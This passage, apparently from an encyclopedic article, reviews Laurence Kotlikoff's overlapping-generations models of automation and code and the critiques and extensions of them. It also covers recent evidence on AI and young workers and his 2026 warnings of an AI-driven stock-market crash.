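Since machines can now produce more than before, a government should be able to make everyone better off. Sachs and Kotlikoff propose that in period 3 the state take 0.25 of the 1.13 machines owned by the old, or 22 percent, and keep them permanently. Each period it would set aside enough of the machines' income to replace them and pay the rest to the young. The old would then have a lifetime utility of 10.48, less than the 11.22 they would have had without the levy but far more than the previous generation's 5.76.

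The first young generation receives 6.07 on top of its wage of 2.53. It saves half of the total, so the economy builds up many more machines and skills. The published table lists the lifetime utility of later generations as 16.40, but some entries in that part of the table are inconsistent. Solving the model's equations again gives about 15.5, which is still more than two and a half times the starting level. The wage stays at 2.03. The young gain because the state gives them the income from some of the machines that compete with them.

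By the same equations, a much smaller levy, about 2.5 percent of the machines, would be enough to keep every later generation at its original utility. That is enough because each unit the state invests returns about twenty units one generation later. This is more than 10 percent a year over thirty years, compared with less than 6 percent before the improvement. If returns rose by less, the state would have to take more. The levy must also come as a surprise, because people who expected it would put more of their savings into training, which the state cannot seize.

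The larger obstacle is political. This remedy requires the government to move resources from old to young, but Kotlikoff's 1996 study of American saving described it doing the opposite for decades. In a newspaper column, *Are Robots Eating Our Lunch?*, Kotlikoff (2017) repeated that redistribution could let everyone gain from smart machines, but he saw "no sign of a Robin Hood in the White House".

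### If the owners of capital save

In the 2012 model, wage earners do all the saving, so any fall in wages reduces investment. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) objected in another IMF working paper, *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, that most American wage earners live from one pay cheque to the next. In their models, ordinary workers save nothing, while capitalists and, in one version, skilled workers do the saving. Better robots cut wages at first under the same condition as in the 2012 model. But the income that workers lose goes to people who invest it, so capital grows, whereas it shrinks in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model.

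In the main version, capitalists invest in robots and in ordinary capital, such as buildings and equipment, until the return on both is back at its original level. By then robot work is cheaper and ordinary capital costs the same as before. Competition prevents firms from keeping the difference, so it goes to workers as higher wages. In one simulation, robots become three times as productive and the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers is 2.5. Wages stay below their starting level for twenty years and end 24 percent above it. Output rises by 71 percent, and labour's share of income falls from 61 to 44 percent. If ordinary capital could not grow, the wage would end 11 percent lower instead. In less favourable simulations, the period of low wages lasts fifty years or more, which means many workers would never see the recovery.

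Two other results from Berg and colleagues are much closer to those of the 2012 model. If robots replace workers perfectly, as in the example with Sachs, wages stay below their starting level forever, even though capitalists never stop investing. If robots replace only low-skilled workers, the low-skilled wage ends 26 to 56 percent lower and the skilled wage 56 to 157 percent higher. A lasting fall in unskilled pay therefore does not depend on who saves. But in the 2012 model everyone is unskilled when young and skilled when old, so the losers are later generations, whereas Berg and colleagues hold the number of skilled workers fixed, so the losers are low-skilled workers of any age.

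The disagreement over saving is partly the older dispute about bequests. The capitalists in Berg's model live forever, which is equivalent to assuming that parents are as altruistic toward their children as Barro supposed. Kotlikoff's tests had found little support for that, but even accidental bequests would pass some of the gains from machines to the young. Ghazanchyan and colleagues added deliberate bequests to the 2012 model and found that all generations can gain without a levy if parents care enough about their children. Parents need less altruism when the return on capital is higher, because each dollar they leave to a child earns more. Ghazanchyan and colleagues still saw a need for public transfers and schooling, since many families have too little to leave.

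### If juniors cannot learn

In the 2012 model, people buy skills with their savings. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) assume instead that people learn by doing junior work. Young workers choose between a traditional sector, where experience does not matter, and a modern sector, where only former juniors can do senior jobs. Machines can do the junior tasks. Workers can borrow and lend freely, and the economy has no stock of machines to build up, so the harm from automation cannot come from a fall in saving.

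When a machine is only just cheap enough to use, it lowers junior pay and raises senior pay by almost the same amount. For example, a modern career might pay 0.333 in youth and 0.667 in old age, while a machine can do junior work for 0.300. Competition pushes junior pay down to 0.300, and in the model senior pay then rises to 0.703. Total pay rises slightly, but at an interest rate of 25 percent between the two periods, its present value falls from 0.867 to 0.862. Some young people therefore choose the traditional sector, although they would have produced more over a lifetime in the modern one. Output rises at first, because the economy still has the senior workers who trained before the machines arrived. It falls below its original level once they retire.

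The two models have opposite implications for very productive machines. In the Sachs–Kotlikoff example, raising machine productivity to 100 instead of 10 would lower long-run utility further, from 4.58 to about 3.6. Asriyan and colleagues found that only mediocre automation does harm, and that sufficiently productive automation raises both output and welfare. They were less hopeful about policy, concluding that any measure that prevents the fall in output must hurt some workers, such as the senior ones who gain when the machines arrive. The 2012 levy also leaves the old poorer than they would be without it, but the windfall in that model is large enough to keep them well ahead of where they started, whereas barely worthwhile automation creates almost no windfall to share.

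Asriyan and colleagues also looked for their mechanism in US Census data from 1970 to 2020. They measured each occupation's exposure to robots by comparing job descriptions with the text of patents, then checked whether the exposed workers in each industry were mostly young. After 1990, industries in which robots threatened the young more than the old lost more jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in this bias was associated with an additional fall in employment of about 10 percent and a rise in the average age of the workforce. The pattern did not appear before 1990, which makes a long-running decline in those industries a less likely explanation. Because the data cover employment in individual industries, they are stronger evidence that such industries shrink than that total output falls. The analysis does not test whether lower pay for the young reduces national saving, the channel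 Sachs and Kotlikoff proposed.

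## "Robots Are Us" and his warnings about AI, 2015–2026

In the 2012 model, machines suddenly become more productive without anyone working to improve them. In Kotlikoff's next model, workers create the technology that later replaces them. He built it with Sachs and two of his doctoral students at Boston University, Seth Benzell and Guillermo LaGarda. LaGarda's thesis, *Essays on Two Contemporary Topics Through an Intergenerational Lens* (2017), also covered smart technologies. Benzell now teaches at Chapman University and still works with Kotlikoff on automation.

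*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) models an economy that produces goods and services. Capital and code make the goods without any labour, and people provide the services. High-tech workers can either write code or work in services, while low-tech workers can only work in services. "Code" means all software, rules and instructions that let machines produce. The paper measures code by usefulness rather than length, since a better program is often shorter. As in the 2012 model, there are two generations and no bequests.

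### How old code competes with new coders

The stock of code follows one rule:

A(this period) = δ × A(last period) + z × H

A is the stock of code, δ the share of old code that is still useful, H the number of coders and z the amount each writes. If 100 coders each write one unit per period and no code lasts (δ = 0), the stock is always 100. If δ rises to 0.7, the same coders raise the stock to 170, then 219, and eventually 333.

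A rise in δ, the share of code that remains useful from one period to the next, starts a boom. Such a rise might come from an invention like the silicon chip. Coders earn rent on their new code and also sell the right to use it later. That right is worthless if code does not last, so coders' pay rises as soon as code becomes more durable. Some service workers then switch to coding, which makes services scarcer and usually raises pay there too.

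The boom ends because old code does the same work as new code. As the stock of code grows, each additional unit adds less to output and earns less rent. Eventually firms need only enough coders to replace the code that wears out. The others return to services and push down prices there. The paper's title refers to this competition between living coders and code written by dead ones. The paper's example is Junior, the 2013 computer chess champion, which could beat any human, so nobody needed to write another program to do that.

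Lower pay then reduces the capital stock. The young divide their savings between capital and the rights to old code:

φ × I = K(next period) + p × δ × A

Here I is their income, φ the share they save, K capital and p the price of code. Capital shrinks because the young save less and spend part of their savings on old code. If it shrinks enough, the economy produces less than before the improvement, an outcome called immiserizing growth. "Robots Are Us" traces this path with the same method of repeated guessing that Auerbach and Kotlikoff used in 1987.

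### Why saving matters so much

In a 2018 revision, Benzell and colleagues raised δ from 0 to 0.7 at two saving rates. In both cases, the two kinds of worker are interchangeable in services, so they earn the same.

| Percentage change from the starting level | Young save 20 percent | Young save 85 percent |
|---|---|---|
| National income, peak | +7.8 | +25.6 |
| National income, long run | −4.2 | +16.8 |
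| Wages, peak | +7.6 | +20.5 |
| Wages, long run | −24.8 | −2.2 |
| Capital, long run | −65 | −35.8 |
| Interest rate, long run | +110.2 | +78.0 |

With low saving, people who are young when the improvement arrives gain 14.2 percent in lifetime utility, while those born in the long run lose 16.5 percent. The economy ends up with about 50 percent more code but fewer than half as many coders. Solving the model's equations shows that capital shrinks because saving, measured in goods, falls by 44 percent and the young use almost two fifths of the remaining saving to buy old code.

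As in the 2012 model, a higher return on savings makes up for lower wages only if people save enough. With a saving rate of 85 percent, later generations are about 16 percent better off even though their wages are slightly lower.

Neither saving rate is an estimate. People would save 20 percent if they discounted the future at a plausible rate of about 4 percent a year. To save 85 percent, they would have to value consumption in old age more than five times as highly as consumption in youth, which is implausible.

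The harm is much less widespread at saving rates between these two. Benzell and colleagues ran ten further simulations, most of them with a saving rate of 50 percent. National income ended below its starting level in only two, and high-tech workers lost in five. Low-tech workers gained in all ten, often because former coders joined them in services and made them more productive. Everyone therefore loses only if saving is low and low-tech workers gain little from working alongside former coders.

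Harm is also less likely if code and capital can easily replace each other. If they are perfect substitutes, one more unit of code is always worth the same, so coders' pay never falls. With an elasticity of substitution of 10, national income ended 36 percent higher and both groups of workers gained more than 30 percent.

The remedy resembles the 2012 levy, except that the government would tax the high-tech workers who gain from the boom. It would invest the money so that capital and wages do not fall.

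### Who should own code

Benzell and colleagues also tested ownership rules in a version of the model where new firms pay a fixed cost to enter and receive some free code. This time δ rises only to 0.25. Workers end up 6.5 percent better off if only one firm at a time can use a piece of code and has to rent it, and 11.5 percent better off if coders can license the same code to every firm at once.

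The results are worse if all code becomes free one period after someone writes it. High-tech workers end up 9.7 percent worse off and low-tech workers 8 percent better off. Coders cannot sell the future use of their work, so they have less reason to write code that would be useful later. But the number of firms more than doubles at first, which "Robots Are Us" counts as an advantage if a few technology companies would otherwise dominate.

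This version of the model weakens the paper's main warning. Firms enter until the free code they receive is worth the cost of entry, which fixes the value of a unit of code. When code becomes more plentiful, some firms close and the value of each unit stays the same. As long as code is private, better code can then only raise coders' pay. The long-run harm returns if something blocks entry, for example if a few companies control the industry.

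### Does old code end the demand for new code?

The think tank Equitable Growth raised a more basic objection within weeks of the paper's publication. Its *Is a line of code more like a factory or a painting?* (2015) pointed out that nobody has had to write Tetris again since 1984, yet programmers still make new games. People also still pay for new films, although a century of old ones exists. Chess suits Kotlikoff's argument because a program that beats every human has met a fixed goal. Most software has no such goal, and finished programs often create a need for others that work with them.

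The history of software so far supports the objection. Software grew from almost nothing in 1960 to more than 1.5 percent of US fixed assets, and in 2016 people in computing and mathematical jobs still earned about 5 percent of all US wages. This does not refute the model, because each of its periods lasts 30 to 40 years and a boom can last a whole period.

The assumption about how long code lasts is harder to defend. If 70 percent of code survives a generation, it loses only about 1 percent a year. Benzell and colleagues mention programs for old nuclear reactors that still run after 50 years, but they also note that US tax rules give licensed software a useful life of three years. If code lost 10 percent of its usefulness each year, only about 3 percent would remain after 35 years, and the economy would barely change from its starting point. General methods probably last longer than the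 programs that contain them, so the true rate may lie well between 1 and 10 percent.

"Robots Are Us" presents mixed evidence for its model. Labour's share of US income fell by 5 to 6 percentage points between 1975 and 2014, as the model predicts. But real interest rates fell from the mid-1980s, while the model predicts a rise. The paper suggests that some other scarce input might explain this, but does not include one in the model.

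*Robots Are Us* has remained a working paper for an unusually long time. The Inter-American Development Bank issued its own version in 2017, and another came from Boston University in 2019. In February 2026 the research catalogue EconPapers listed the original and the 2019 version, but no journal article. Kotlikoff says that one journal after another rejected the paper as too conjectural.

### A larger model with a different result

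Kotlikoff, Benzell, LaGarda and Victor Yifan Ye then put automation into a far more detailed model in *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (2021). The model covers 17 regions, which together hold 99 percent of the world's population, and each region has workers with low, middle and high skills. Firms adopt new technology, which uses more capital and more high-skilled labour, only when it is profitable. In the main simulation, the trends in US production since 1980 continue until 2050.

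By 2050, automation raises output by 5.1 percent in the United States and 12.9 percent in western Europe, compared with a world without it. Capital moves to the regions that automate, so other regions can lose capital and output. Mexico, for example, has 9.2 percent less capital and produces 3.6 percent less. Within the United States, the high-skilled wage rises by 28.8 percent between 2017 and 2050, while the low-skilled wage falls by 22.8 percent. Automation leaves 71.5 percent of the world's workers worse off in 2050, although the average loss is only 0.9 percent of lifetime welfare.

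In Kotlikoff's most realistic model, the fall in saving that causes the harm in *Robots Are Us* is "relatively unimportant". Wages do not fall enough to move much income from young savers to old spenders, and the world ends up with more capital than it would have had without automation. The model thus supports his concern about inequality but not his prediction of a general decline. It assumes that technology keeps changing much as it did before generative AI, so faster change could have a larger effect on saving.

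A basic income costing between 3.9 and 5.1 percent of US output could let every American generation gain. The government would fund it by borrowing for twenty years and then raise average income tax rates by 5 to 14 percentage points. High-skilled workers would keep about half their gain. In August 2026, *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, used a 17-region model of the same kind to study population change. Each country in the model again decides every year whether to automate.

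### Lost earnings, not rogue robots

Kotlikoff returned to the stronger warning in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, an essay for general readers that probably dates from about 2025, since it describes the 2015 paper as a decade old. He argues that the main problem is code that makes workers redundant, as the combustion engine did to horses, rather than robots that kill people. The United States had 25 million working horses a century ago and has fewer than 7 million horses today, most of them idle. He adds that people who lose their earnings cannot buy what machines make, and that the young cannot save enough to maintain the capital stock.

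He mainly criticizes a 2018 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, *The Race between Man and Machine*. In their model, inventors choose between automating existing tasks and creating new ones for people. High wages and low interest rates make automation more profitable. Once automation has lowered wages, however, inventing work that uses cheap labour becomes profitable. This correction prevents complete automation, though wages may take a long time to recover. There is some historical support for this, since cars put coachmen out of work but also created many new occupations.

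Kotlikoff objects that only humans can invent new tasks in the model, whereas AI now helps to discover drugs and can write its own code. But workers' pay depends on who performs the new tasks, not on who invents them. If AI designs a treatment that needs nurses, it has created work for people. His objection becomes much stronger if AI can also perform new tasks as soon as they appear, because cheap labour would then give inventors little reason to create jobs for people.

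He also objects that Acemoglu and Restrepo assume households live forever, which implies a kind of altruism between generations that his own tests had found evidence against. But their argument that new tasks for workers can offset automation does not depend on altruism. In the low-saving case of *Robots Are Us*, wages fall by a quarter and the interest rate doubles, conditions that should lead inventors to create work for people. The 2018 revision partly answers this by letting firms choose between code that replaces labour and code that replaces capital. Long-run harm is still possible, but only if the improvement favours labour-replacing code. Neither model can show whether AI does so.

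### Young workers in 2026

Kotlikoff argued that demand for coders was already falling, citing a Washington Post report that employment of computer programmers was at a 45-year low. That figure excludes software developers, a far larger group that US statistics count separately.

Newer data give his claim some support, at least for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026. They found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. But in occupations exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. In the November 2025 version, which named software engineering as highly exposed, the relative decline was 16 percent. Employers were mainly hiring fewer young people, not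 dismissing more. The gap was concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaces human tasks, and excluding computer occupations did not eliminate it.

The authors call these findings descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used one such survey and found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

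Both results can be true, since a graduate who fails to find a programming job may take another one. In *Robots Are Us*, too, former coders work in services and nobody is unemployed. However, the model implies lower pay, and the payroll data show no comparable adjustment in base pay so far. Experienced workers have not fallen behind either, although in the model old code should compete with coders of every age. Asriyan and colleagues' mechanism, in which machines take over junior tasks, fits this age pattern better.

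### The crash forecast

In 2026 Kotlikoff discussed AI repeatedly on his podcast, Economics Matters. His guests included Betsey Stevenson, who discussed AI and the labour market in September. In another episode, Benzell explained how AI models improve with scale and how much money they could save by replacing people. Kotlikoff wrote in his introduction, *Seth Benzell is Back to Update Us on All things AI*, that the ten leading AI companies made up a third of the value of the S&P 500 index and that none showed a profit. Taken literally, this is wrong, because companies that large include Nvidia and Microsoft, which are very profitable. Doubt about profits is reasonable only for the AI business itself.

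By the autumn Kotlikoff was warning of a crash. On 30 October he spoke to Paul Kedrosky, an investor and a fellow at MIT. In *Talking a Spectacular AI-Fueled Stock Market Crash* (2026), Kotlikoff wrote that he was "gobsmacked that someone actually agreed with me", and that AI's hold over the stock market could cause the "Greatest Recession of 2027". Other economists were less sure. Paul Krugman, in a conversation he published in November as *bubbel trubbel* (2026), said he was uncertain whether AI was a bubble. Jared Bernstein called it "probably a bubble" but still expected AI to raise productivity significantly.

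On 23 November Kotlikoff spoke to Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, whom he described as much more optimistic than himself. According to Kotlikoff's summary, in *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI* (2026), AI is on track to account for more than half of US net investment by 2028, but Slok saw no sign yet of its effects on national productivity or employment. They also discussed the possibility that AI greatly raises productivity without earning enough profit to justify the investment. In that case the country would gain even though shareholders lost money, unless falling share prices caused a recession.

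The crash forecast is separate from the warning in *Robots Are Us*. Share prices can collapse within months because AI disappoints or because competition eliminates its profits. Households then spend less, companies stop building data centres, and a recession may follow. In the paper's model, which has no mispriced shares or unemployment, the decline takes generations and happens because the technology works. Neither a recession in 2027 nor a rising stock market would therefore settle whether the model is right. A crash also affects the generations differently from the model's decline. It hurts the old most, as owners of shares, and lets young people who still have jobs buy shares more cheaply.
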